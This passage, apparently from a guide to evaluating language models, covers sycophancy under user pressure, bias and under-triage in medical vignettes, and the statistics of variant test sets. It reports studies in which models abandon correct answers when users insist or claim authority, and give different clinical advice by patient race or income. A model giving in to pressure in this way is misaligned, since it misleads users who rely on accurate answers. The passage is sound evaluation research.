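The models that were less stable without pressure tended to be more stable under it, with a rank correlation of about −0.7 between the last two columns. Reasoning probably explains much of this. A model that reasons at length can reach a borderline verdict in different ways, which makes its verdicts vary more between runs, but it can also check a challenge before accepting it. The two versions of Grok-4.1 fit this explanation. Among the six models without reasoning, the two columns are only weakly related. A tester who picked the judge with the steadiest verdicts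 without pressure would have chosen Claude 4.6 Opus, which changed about half of its verdicts under pressure.

### Justified revision and capitulation

A model that never changed its verdict would score perfectly on a test of flip rates, but nobody could correct its mistakes. If the customer with the toaster points out that the 30 days run from delivery, not from the order, the model should reverse its refusal. Insistence alone gives the model no new information, although it could still check the dates and find its mistake.

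*FIGS* (2026) makes the same distinction using terms from social psychology. It classes insistence, distress and status as "normative influence", which gives a model no reason to change a well-supported answer, and new facts and reasons as "informational influence", which may give it one. *BeliefScope* (2026) varies evidence and pressure independently to separate their effects.

A test also needs to challenge wrong first answers. *Who Flips?* challenged only right ones, and seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of them. A low rate in such a test could mean that a model rejects only bad arguments or that it rejects all arguments. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of questions about images, challenged both right and wrong answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up right answers least often of any model but also corrected the fewest wrong ones. Grok 4.6 kept its right answers nearly as often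 and corrected considerably more of its wrong ones.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, used only questions that a model had answered the same way four times. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the right answer when it was wrong, in the same words. The user gave no reasons beyond claims such as expertise or a cited textbook. The researchers summarised the results with a measure from signal detection theory:

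d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of conversations with a correct user in which the model gives in, and F is the same share for incorrect users. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that gives in to 80% of correct users and 20% of incorrect ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. A model that gives in to 90% of correct users and 70% of incorrect ones has a d′ of 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76, so it corrects more of its mistakes but is worse at telling the two kinds of user apart.

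The two GPT-6 models had values between 1.5 and 1.8, and they gave in to wrong users in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in 96 to 100% of the time whether or not the user was right. More forceful wording had little added effect on most models and made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in. The comparison is imperfect because the questions a model gets wrong are usually harder than those it gets right.

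Huang and Zhang studied how models changed their answers to arithmetic problems. When users disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. Under most kinds of polite pressure, 70 to 91% of its replies showed numerical work, compared with 15% without pressure. About nine in ten of the replies that showed work ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when users stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A flip rate would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from the cases where Haiku gave in to the user.

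Training a model to resist pressure can also make it ignore evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to keep right answers when users objected. On a fact-checking task, the trained Llama 3.1 8B gave in to unsupported objections 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 percentage points less often when given evidence. Instructions can have the same effect. Basta and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to change an answer only for reasons that still held on re-examination. When users claimed authority, the share of conversations in which the model gave in fell from 97% to 11% if the user was wrong, but also from 99% to 38% if the user was right.

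### Which decisions are likely to hold

A model's stability without pressure is more useful for comparing its decisions with each other than for comparing it with other models. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times, then suggested a new, wrong answer. When all the repeated answers had agreed, the models switched to the suggestion 10 to 29% of the time on average, depending on the subject. When the answers had varied, they switched 30 to 40% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the gap between these two rates was 16 percentage points on business questions but less than 2 on medical diagnosis.

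Cases where a model's answers are unanimous can still account for many of the changes under pressure, because there are so many such cases. Huang and Zhang asked models 21 times for a verdict on each of 240 moral dilemmas, then showed them an opposing opinion. The opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5's verdict by 92 points on the ten dilemmas where its answers had been most divided, and by 18 points where all 21 had agreed. Yet in the three models that the opinion moved most, the unanimous cases produced about half of the total effect. A tester who applied pressure only to unstable decisions would miss those changes.

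In *Jagged Judges*, agreement between models predicted which verdicts would change under pressure better than a single model's consistency did. For each item, the researchers counted how many of the nine models gave the most common first verdict. In all 84 combinations of task and pressure, verdicts changed less often on items where more models had agreed. The average strength of the rank correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.42 for consistency over exact repeats and 0.37 for consistency when the arguments changed order.

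The researchers suggest that models disagree most on items that are hard to label, where a small push is enough to change a verdict. Human labels support this. On one safety dataset, claims that reviewers agreed flipped 37% of binary verdicts where the human annotators had been split and 27% where they had been unanimous. A verdict can still be wrong even when a large majority supports it.

Basta and colleagues' results show that the stability of a model's answers under neutral conditions is a poor guide to how many will hold under pressure. They challenged only answers that a model had given on all four attempts. Llama 3.3 70B changed only 4% of its right answers when the user neutrally asked it to double-check, but it abandoned nearly all of them when the user argued for a wrong answer.

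Yielding on questions also does not predict yielding on actions. In another part of the study, the same models worked as customer-service agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama 3.3 70B, never made the change for an unverified user in 960 conversations each. Unlike the exam questions, the rule and the system message gave the models something definite to check. The shop's return policy and delivery records could do the same, but the shop would have to test this on its own requests, with both customers who wrongly dispute a refusal and customers who rightly dispute one.

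## Case vignettes in medicine and hiring

The shop can check its return policy to see which details of a request matter, but in medicine and hiring, working this out is often the hard part of the job. A fever should make a doctor more worried about a painful shoulder, but the patient's income should not. Researchers test whether models' answers reflect this difference by using clinical vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient that call for a decision, such as how soon the patient needs care.

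In a factorial design, researchers vary several details of a vignette and write a version for every combination. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese language models, varied each patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance. Each detail had two values, so each of the 19 cases had 32 (2^5) versions. The symptoms and medical facts were the same in all versions of a case. Each model answered every version 25 times, giving 15,200 answers per model.

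The main effect of income is the difference between the average result on the 16 high-income versions and on the 16 low-income versions. Both halves contain the same mix of the other four details, so those cannot cause the difference. The design can also reveal interactions, for example if lacking insurance changes the advice only for low-income patients. But each added two-valued detail doubles the number of versions.

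The researchers chose complaints, such as headache and chest pain, that they considered to have little or no connection with a patient's background. This assumption is weakest for sex. Abdominal pain in a woman may come from a complication of pregnancy, so the correct list of possible diagnoses can differ between women and men.

### Changing the patient's background

Omar and colleagues published a much larger test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's background but kept the clinical information fixed. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six from each model for each version.

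Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the text described the patient as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. Models also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients. The patterns appeared in all nine models, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines explained them.

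A flip rate would not have revealed this bias, because it doesn't measure the direction of the changes. A model might change its advice on 10% of cases when the patient's income changes. If half of those changes lead to more scans and half to fewer, neither income group gets more scans on average. If all of them go the same way, one group systematically gets more scans than the other. The main effect distinguishes these possibilities, but it can be zero for a model that changes its advice often, so a tester needs both measures.

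Neither measure shows which advice was right. The wealthy patients may have received unnecessary scans, or the others may have missed scans they needed. To find out, someone has to judge the clinical case itself.

### Adding a warning sign

Changed-answer variants test the opposite failure, in which a model overlooks a detail that matters. For *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026) wrote 80 vignettes about shoulder and elbow problems. In 24 of them, a warning sign such as a suspected joint infection or a loss of blood supply called for urgent evaluation. The researchers gave each vignette to ChatGPT (GPT-5.2 Instant) with three prompts, one asking for an answer to a patient, one for advice to a general physician and one for advice to an orthopaedic surgeon. Two surgeons rated the answers without being told which prompt had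 produced them.

| Prompt written for | Urgent cases under-triaged | Average quality score, all cases (0 to 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 10 of 24 (41.7%) | 5.67 |
| General physician | 6 of 24 (25.0%) | 6.48 |
| Specialist | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 7.12 |

Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs. How urgently a shoulder problem needs care doesn't depend on who reads the answer, so the three prompts should have led to the same urgency. The trend is worrying because patients are the least able to notice a mistake. However, the raters also counted an answer as under-triage if it used urgent words but included reassurance that might cause delay. The request for friendly language in the prompt for patients may have encouraged such reassurance.

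The comparison also rests on only 24 patients. Gökmen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.049 for the difference between the patient and specialist prompts, using a test that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Both sets concern the same patients, so a paired test would be more suitable. It would give a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.09, depending on how many cases the model missed under both prompts.

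In a separate test, 20 pairs of vignettes differed in a single clinical detail, such as fever, a history of cancer or muscle weakness. The model's advice failed to change appropriately in 6 pairs (30%), usually because it did not become more urgent when the warning sign appeared. The researchers call this "decision instability", but in most of these pairs the model wrongly kept the same decision, which a test of rewordings alone would have counted as a success. With only 20 pairs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 12 to 54%. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so some of the failures may be run-to-run variation.

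Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used changed-answer variants on a larger scale in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They combined psychiatric conditions with risks, such as depression with self-neglect, to make 28 kinds of case. GPT-5.4 wrote four versions of each, one each for patients who needed routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, or immediate help. These versions are less tightly matched than the shoulder pairs, because GPT-5.4 wrote each one separately and more than one detail could differ.

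The 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. But their average accuracy over the four levels of urgency was 53%, and it was 20% for patients who needed an assessment within a week. Of all the errors, 97% overstated the urgency, and chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate it more. A program that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies, so a low rate of missed emergencies means little without the results for the other levels.

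Most of the errors were stable. When Weilnhammer and colleagues sent the same messages twice more, the urgency ratings hardly changed (the intraclass correlation was 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). Having a different model write the patients' messages changed average accuracy by less than one point. The chatbots were good at ranking cases by urgency, but many set their thresholds too low.

Such a stable bias can be corrected. The researchers worked out a relabelling rule for each chatbot, which might change "within 48 hours" to "within a week". When they applied the rules to newly worded messages about the same cases, accuracy rose without more missed emergencies. The rules would not have worked if the errors had been random. Whether they also work on new cases is unknown.

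### The test of ChatGPT Health

In Ramaswamy and colleagues' 2026 factorial test, also in *Nature Medicine*, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe the test's design in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In each of 30 pairs of vignettes, one vignette included measurements such as laboratory results, and the other gave only symptoms and history. Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and whether the text played down the symptoms. The other clinical facts stayed the same. ChatGPT Health answered each version once, for a total of 960 answers.

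Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports no significant effects of race, gender or access to care. This doesn't contradict the findings of Omar and colleagues, whose test was far larger and covered procedures and mental health referrals as well as urgency. Playing down the symptoms, a stress variant, did shift advice towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7, which would raise a 10% chance of less urgent advice to 57%.

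The headline figure comes from only four vignettes, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each vignette had 16 versions, giving 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 were for asthma. Because the 16 versions of a vignette share almost all their content, the figure is weak evidence about emergencies in general.

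In one of the asthma vignettes, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department for the reference (baseline) version, but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for the other 15 versions. A test using only the reference version would have counted as a success. Without exact repeats, nobody can tell whether the details of the reference version or chance produced the different answer.

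Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the 60 reference versions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. A doctor checked the 60 patient-style rewrites and rejected 8 for changing the urgency or content, and the researchers replaced those 8.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
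|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One of four letters | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled between the first row and the third. The graders labeled every under-triaged free-text answer to the patient-style emergencies "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The graders had to reduce this plan to one letter and scored only its main recommendation. Some of the apparent under-triage therefore comes from the scoring, though the models may also have given different advice when they had to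 choose a letter.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, the format had the opposite effect. Three models chose the letter for emergency care in at most 24% of attempts at an asthma case, but always recommended emergency care in free text. A tester can't assume that either format gives the more accurate result.

The answer key is also open to dispute. The doctor who audited the answers disagreed that the asthma patient, who could speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses, had to go to the emergency department immediately. If the doctor is right, ChatGPT Health's 15 matching answers were defensible and the one different answer was overcautious. Removing measurements from a vignette while keeping its label creates a similar problem, because the right advice can depend on what the patient knows.

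One product's results also do not carry over to others. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, a medical model, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the same benchmark. The rate was 25% when the prompts contained only symptoms and zero when they included measurements. On a different set of high-risk respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found under-triage in 8% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1.

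### Dilemmas without a single right answer

Good doctors disagree about some medical decisions, so those decisions have no answer key. For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) wrote four such dilemmas about hospital patients. They asked six models about each one five times, in separate sessions and with identical wording. The table counts each model by its most common recommendation.

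| Decision | Recommendations of the six models | Models with five identical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Give blood to a heart patient just below the usual threshold? | 4 yes, 2 no | 2 |
| Restart a blood thinner soon after a bleeding ulcer? | 3 yes, 3 no | 2 |
| Discharge a patient whose kidney test has worsened slightly? | 3 yes, 3 no | 4 |
| Give a temporary blood thinner around a procedure? | 1 yes, 5 no | 4 |

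Landon and colleagues collected five yes/no answers from each model on each dilemma. In half of the 24 combinations of model and dilemma, at least one answer differed from the others. They measured consistency as the share of answers that matched the most common one. With five answers, that share cannot fall below 0.6, and coin tosses would average 0.69. The models averaged 0.85, but Grok 3 averaged 0.65, which is no more consistent than coin tosses.

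Stability matters even when a case has no right answer, because two patients in the same condition should not receive different treatment just because their doctors asked on different days. But a doctor who asks more than once and gets different answers can learn that the decision is close. With a single query, the doctor sees only a recommendation and its reasons, and none of the models explicitly pointed out the uncertainty built into these cases. A model might be most useful if it consistently answered that both options are defensible and gave the facts that would favour each.

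OpenEvidence gave the same recommendation in all five sessions on every dilemma. It also gave the shortest and most authoritative answers, and in the bleeding ulcer case it was the only model that did not mention the patient's risk of stroke. Gemini 2.0 Flash advised all five times against discharging the patient whose kidney test had worsened, but it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. Keeping the patient in hospital was reasonable, but the model's reason was wrong, so a tester should check the reasons even when either decision is acceptable.

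Variants that should change the answer are useful even when the original dilemma has no correct answer. Doctors may disagree about giving blood at a haemoglobin level of 6.9, but the argument for a transfusion becomes much stronger if the level drops to 5 or the patient develops chest pain. A model that did not move towards a transfusion would be wrong, whatever it had recommended before. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* applied the same logic by reversing the patient's values.

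When two answers are acceptable, the answer key can include both. The ChatGPT Health test accepted two answers for 24 of its 60 vignettes. Weilnhammer and colleagues did the same for 48 of their 112, because clinicians' ratings of those cases were split between two neighbouring levels of urgency. A model that alternates between the two accepted answers can then have perfect all-variant accuracy and zero decision stability. Whether to count that against the model depends on how much its users value consistent treatment.

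### Evidence and wording in job interviews

An interviewer may not have enough information to accept or reject an applicant. An applicant who doesn't mention checking for duplicate orders may be careless, or may have left that step out of a short answer. A model that rejects the applicant under every wording is stable, but it has treated the omission as evidence of poor practice.

Alsayed's study of automated interviews tested whether the system's decisions were stable and whether it had enough evidence to make them. Each job skill had three criteria. The system recommended an applicant only if the answer contained positive evidence for all three, and rejected an applicant if the answer contained evidence of poor practice on any of them. Otherwise it deferred. It also had to quote the applicant's words, and a program confirmed that the quotation appeared in the answer. If the standard, conversational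 and concise wordings of an answer had the same meaning, the system made a decision only when it reached the same one for all three wordings.

The final test used 216 synthetic answers about software engineering, customer support and operations. The table compares the full system with simpler ones, including a baseline that only scored each criterion from 1 to 4.

| Method | Answers decided | Decisions that differed from the reference |
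|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 71.3% | 3 of 154 (1.9%) |
| Evidence check | 92.6% | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Evidence and quotation checks | 90.3% | 8 of 195 (4.1%) |
| Evidence, quotation and stability checks | 85.2% | 7 of 184 (3.8%) |

The stability check deferred 11 more decisions, 10 of which had agreed with the reference. Those 10 came from five sets of wordings in which the system had recommended the applicant twice and deferred once, so in each set one deferral blocked two apparently correct recommendations. The check did better in an earlier round, when 11 of the 26 decisions it deferred (42%) differed from the reference, compared with 13.5% of all decisions before the check. Stability was therefore somewhat informative about correctness in that round, but one error among 11 deferrals is too few to show whether it was in the final test.

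Most of the remaining errors involved applicants whose answers were meant to contain too little evidence. On its own, the evidence check recommended six applicants whom the reference did not support, all from that group, and the full system still recommended four. These counts depend on the accuracy of the reference, which came mainly from a model in the same family as the one that wrote the answers.

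In the final test, an AI-assisted review judged that the three wordings differed in meaning in 25 of the 72 sets and was uncertain about one more. Shortening an answer can remove the reason for a decision, and the interviewer may want to hear that reason.

Even when the facts stay the same, the wording can be relevant to the job. An employer can learn something about an applicant for customer support from a blunt explanation of a refund, but may learn little about an applicant's ability to repair a software fault from a blunt explanation of it. The test would be clearer if the system scored technical skill and communication separately. A rewording that preserves the facts should not change the technical score, but it may justifiably change the communication score. If the system gives only one overall recommendation, a change in that recommendation could reflect either a bias about style or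 a fair judgement of communication.

Similarly, in medicine, a confused message may be harder for a model to read, but the confusion may also be a symptom. A tester who rewrites the message in clear prose could remove the sign that should have made the advice more urgent.

### Tidy cases and real patients

Written cases usually contain what the decision requires and little else. The messages in the psychiatric study had a median length of 564 words and included every fact needed to judge urgency. The ChatGPT Health vignettes used the first person, but they gave exact durations and numbers of inhaler doses, and half included measurements. Whoever wrote these cases had already decided which facts mattered, and deciding that is a large part of a doctor's work.

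Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, damaged the text of test cases by adding typing errors, replacing words with others that sound alike, or removing words. They tested three language models on classifying the sentiment of tweets and the subject of medical abstracts, and two of the models on answering questions about medical notes. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons (56%), but these comparisons cover only 72 combinations of model, task and damage, each measured in three or four ways. Removing words did the most harm, possibly because the missing words contained the answer.

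In this study, "stable" means only that the overall score held up; the model may still have changed its decision on individual cases. A better score can also be misleading. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease", but the model classified it as a tumour. When Joshi and colleagues garbled words such as "carcinoma", the model gave the expected label. The score improved because the garbling hid the evidence for the tumour classification, which was also medically reasonable.

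Real people change more than the spelling when they describe a case. In a 2026 trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public received medical scenarios and had to decide what care to seek, using either a language model or whatever other resources they would normally use. Ranji explains in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the model gave accurate advice on its own but was far less accurate when people supplied the information. Some people left out important facts or misunderstood the reply, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or answered similar symptoms inconsistently. The scenarios were invented, so the participants were not frightened or in pain as real patients might be.

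Testing a model with a single message also leaves out the rest of the conversation. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, about 60% of the free-text answers recommended more urgent care on the condition of something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% asked at least one question. A real patient could reply, and the model could then have a good reason to change its advice. The researchers propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model can ask questions and receive the same information.

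Emergencies are also far more common in vignettes than in ordinary use, and made up a quarter of the psychiatric cases. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for help, and only 1% need immediate care while the rest need routine care. At that study's error rates, the chatbot would under-triage about 6 of the 100 emergencies and give overly urgent advice to about 5,300 of the other 9,900 people. The benchmark can estimate each error rate for cases like its own, but predicting how many people a service would misdirect also requires knowing who uses it.

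## How to build a variant set and analyse the results

Many disputes over variant tests are about choices the testers made before any model answered: which details to vary, whether an edit changed the right answer, and whether ten answers to one case counted as ten pieces of evidence. The steps below settle those choices in advance. They use the shop's return requests, but they would also work for a triage service or an interview system.

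### From a decision to a set of variants

1. Write down the decision and every value it can take. For the shop, these are accept, refuse and pass to an employee. If the model replies in free text, also write the rule that turns a reply into one of the three, because "yes, if you still have the receipt" could count as any of them.
2. List the changes that users really make. Old messages are the best source. Customers misspell words, paste in a whole order confirmation or ask about two items at once.
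3. Decide for each change whether the right decision should stay the same or change, and note why. The person responsible for the returns policy should do this before seeing any output from the model.
4. Draw variants at random from the list. Don't keep only the ones that cause the most mistakes.
5. Ask people who don't know what result the test expects to check the variants, since both paraphrases and "irrelevant" additions can change a question unnoticed.
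6. Send some of the inputs again without changing anything.
7. Fix the analysis before running the test, including which measure decides the matter and how large a difference would count.

For the kettle that arrived on 3 March, the third step might produce this list:

| Change to the request | Right decision |
|---|---|
| Typing errors and slang | Accept, as before |
| The order date appears next to the delivery date | Accept, as before |
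| The customer says a manager has already refused | Accept, as before |
| The request comes on 28 April instead of 28 March | Refuse |
| The customer says they have used the kettle | Unclear, because the policy doesn't mention use |

The last change shouldn't go into the test until the shop has decided what its policy is.

The random draw in step 4 should reflect how often each kind of message arrives. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) treats every change that preserves the meaning as equally likely. That is a reasonable default when nobody knows how people will use a model, but a shop knows how its customers write. If 60% of them write casually and 5% paste in an order confirmation, an equal mix would give the pasted confirmations far too much weight. A deliberate search for the worst wording is also useful, but its results should go in a separate table.

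When the model chooses from a list, the order of the options needs to vary too. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) had five AI systems label social media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. They wrote four versions of the question and arranged the options so that each emotion appeared once in each position. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, picked the first option about 36% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position had no effect. However, each wording always came with the same order, so nobody can tell how much of the model's instability came from the wording and how much from the order. Li and Ni avoided this problem by combining every wording with every order, which required 16 versions of each question instead of four.

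Some differences between prompts shouldn't be averaged over. Li and Ni average over a setting only if the published result won't name it. They average over wordings, since nobody reports "accuracy with the third wording", but analyse the number of solved examples separately, since people do report "accuracy with two solved examples". On school science questions, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 points without solved examples and led it by 16.6 points with two. An average over both settings puts Qwen2 ahead by 6.4 points and hides the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals on four benchmarks, and averaging produced a single winner for 15 of them. A shop that receives requests by both web form and chat should report results for the two separately.

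An analysis plan matters most when a result falls close to a threshold. Piccolo and colleagues called a system stable if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for its typical score variation across the four versions was below 2 points. For Strands Decider 2B, a small model built to choose among options, the upper end was 2.04 points, so they called the result inconclusive. They had chosen the 2-point margin before comparing any systems, but they wrote the rule for stability after seeing the first results. They listed this as a departure from their plan, so readers can give the verdict less weight.

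Setting a margin also keeps a tester from treating "no significant difference" as "no difference". Jev, an untrained system, scored on average 0.9 points below a model trained on each dataset. The difference was not significant, but its 90% interval ran from 4.0 points below to 0.7 above. Piccolo and colleagues calculated that they would have needed test sets four to seven times as large to show that two such systems were within 2 points of each other, even if the systems were truly equal. A tester who does this calculation first may decide to collect more cases or ask a less demanding question.

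### Separating wording from run-to-run variation

Suppose the shop tests four wordings on the same requests and runs each one twice, with these accuracies:

| | First run | Second run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 82% | 80% | 81% |
| Wording 2 | 78% | 80% | 79% |
| Wording 3 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Wording 4 | 75% | 77% | 76% |

Piccolo and colleagues' method splits this variation into two parts. The tester finds the part that comes from the runs by squaring the difference between the two runs of each wording, halving the square, and averaging over the wordings. This gives a variance of (4 + 4 + 0 + 4) / 8 = 1.5, or a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Halving is necessary because the difference between two runs has twice the variance of a single run.

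The four averages have a variance of 5.6, but part of this comes from differences between runs. Averaging two runs leaves half of the run-to-run variance, so the tester subtracts 0.75. The remaining 4.8 is the variance due to wording, a standard deviation of 2.2 points. In this example, wording matters more than chance differences between runs. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the tester sets the estimate for wording to zero.

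For GPT-6 Luna, a general language model from OpenAI, Piccolo and colleagues found that the prompt and the run contributed about equally to the variation, with standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences between prompts therefore explained only part of the 0.013 variation across prompts in the first set of runs. For Jev, the prompt contributed 0.007 and the run 0.004. All of these figures are rough because they come from only two runs of four prompts.

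The two runs were about ten days apart, so the effects of an update to either service in between would have been counted as run-to-run variation. One of the ten datasets happened to contain every text twice, so both systems answered exact repeats within the same set of runs. Luna's answers to the two copies differed 4.0% of the time and Jev's 1.1%. Between the two sets of runs, across all ten datasets, the rates were similar, at 4.6% for Luna and 1.1% for Jev, so updates probably contributed little to the variation.

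Luna's score barely moved between runs, but nearly one answer in twenty changed, so the shop should compare individual decisions as well as scores. To estimate the effect of wording, it can subtract the flip rate between exact repeats from the flip rate between wordings, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did for graders. Repeating each of 200 different requests once is enough to measure a 5% flip rate to within about 3 percentage points.

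In draft guidance on AI in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration defines repeatability as agreement under the same conditions and reproducibility as agreement under different conditions chosen in advance. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) turns these definitions into measures for language models. Each of three models answered 518 exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease 100 times under each of five prompts, for a total of 912,000 answers. Each prompt asked for a different style of diagnostic reasoning.

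Shyr and colleagues scored repeatability and reproducibility in two ways, first by comparing numerical summaries of the answers' meaning and then by using the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. On the exam questions, ChatGPT-4's scores did not differ between cases it had diagnosed correctly and cases it had got wrong, except for the word-probability score for repeatability when the prompt asked for intuitive reasoning.

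This is weaker evidence than it seems against using stability as a sign of correctness. Two long answers can be very similar overall and still name different diseases. The word-probability score for reproducibility has a bigger flaw, because it compares only the model's average uncertainty under each prompt. A model that answered meningitis under one prompt and migraine under another, with the same average uncertainty, would get a perfect score. Shyr and colleagues also took their labels of right and wrong from an earlier study's ChatGPT-4 answers, so they compared the spread of 100 new answers with the correctness of an old one. To find out whether the diagnosis is stable, a tester should extract it from each answer and compare the diagnoses.

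### How many cases and how many variants

A test with 100 cases and ten variants of each produces 1,000 answers. As with the GSM-Symbolic templates, these are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, explains that statisticians call the mistake of treating such answers as independent pseudoreplication.

The correction comes from survey research, where people in the same household tend to answer alike. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between cases. With m variants per case, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

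design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For ten variants per case (m = 10) and a correlation of 0.6, this is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. The 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 156 independent ones (1,000 / 6.4). At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 1.3 points for 1,000 independent answers. If some cases have more variants than others, the average number per case is a good enough value for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

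| Cases | Variants of each | Answers | Equivalent independent answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 156 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 166 | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 294 | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 625 | 1.6 points |

Using ten times as many variants of the same 100 cases improves the estimate by a tenth of a point, while adding new cases helps much more. The equivalent number of independent cases never exceeds 100 / 0.6, or about 167, however many variants the tester adds.

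New cases also cost more than variants, because someone has to work out the right answer to each. Suppose a new case costs as much as 20 extra variants, and results on variants of the same case have a correlation of 0.6. The cheapest way to reach a given precision is then √(20 × 0.4 / 0.6), or about four, variants per case. A tester may still want more variants to find out which cases are stable, but each case provides only one result for decision stability. If 70% of 100 cases are stable, the standard error of that figure is 4.6 percentage points, whether each case had five variants or fifty.

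The right value of ρ depends on the task and on what varies. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 among ten ratings of the same item by the same model, so the ten ratings were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, gave each of 120 prompts to four models five times. The correlation was 0.26, but with 20 answers per prompt, the 2,400 answers were worth only about 407 independent ones.

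A tester can get the correct standard error without estimating ρ by averaging the results within each case, then dividing the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of cases. In the example, the averages for the 100 cases would have a standard deviation of about 32 points, giving a standard error of about 3.2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar correction for reading tests with several questions about one passage and for questions translated into many languages. The mixed model described earlier handles more complicated designs. With fewer than about 50 cases, corrections of this kind tend to understate the error, so a tester with 20 cases should not rely heavily on a narrow interval.

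### Comparisons within cases

Correlation between results on variants of the same case makes extra variants less informative about average accuracy, but it makes a comparison of two wordings more precise. Suppose the shop wants to know whether casual messages lower accuracy. If it words 100 requests formally and a different 100 casually, and accuracy is about 80%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 5.7 points. If it words the same 100 requests both ways (a repeated-measures design), the standard error falls to 3.6 points at a correlation of 0.6. With separate groups, the shop would need 250 requests in each to match that precision.

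*Who Gets Named* makes the same distinction. Each prompt was in a single language, so comparing languages meant comparing different prompts, which required a wider margin of error. Comparisons between models were more precise because all four models answered every prompt. Applying the design effect to the model comparisons as well would have made their margin of error too large.

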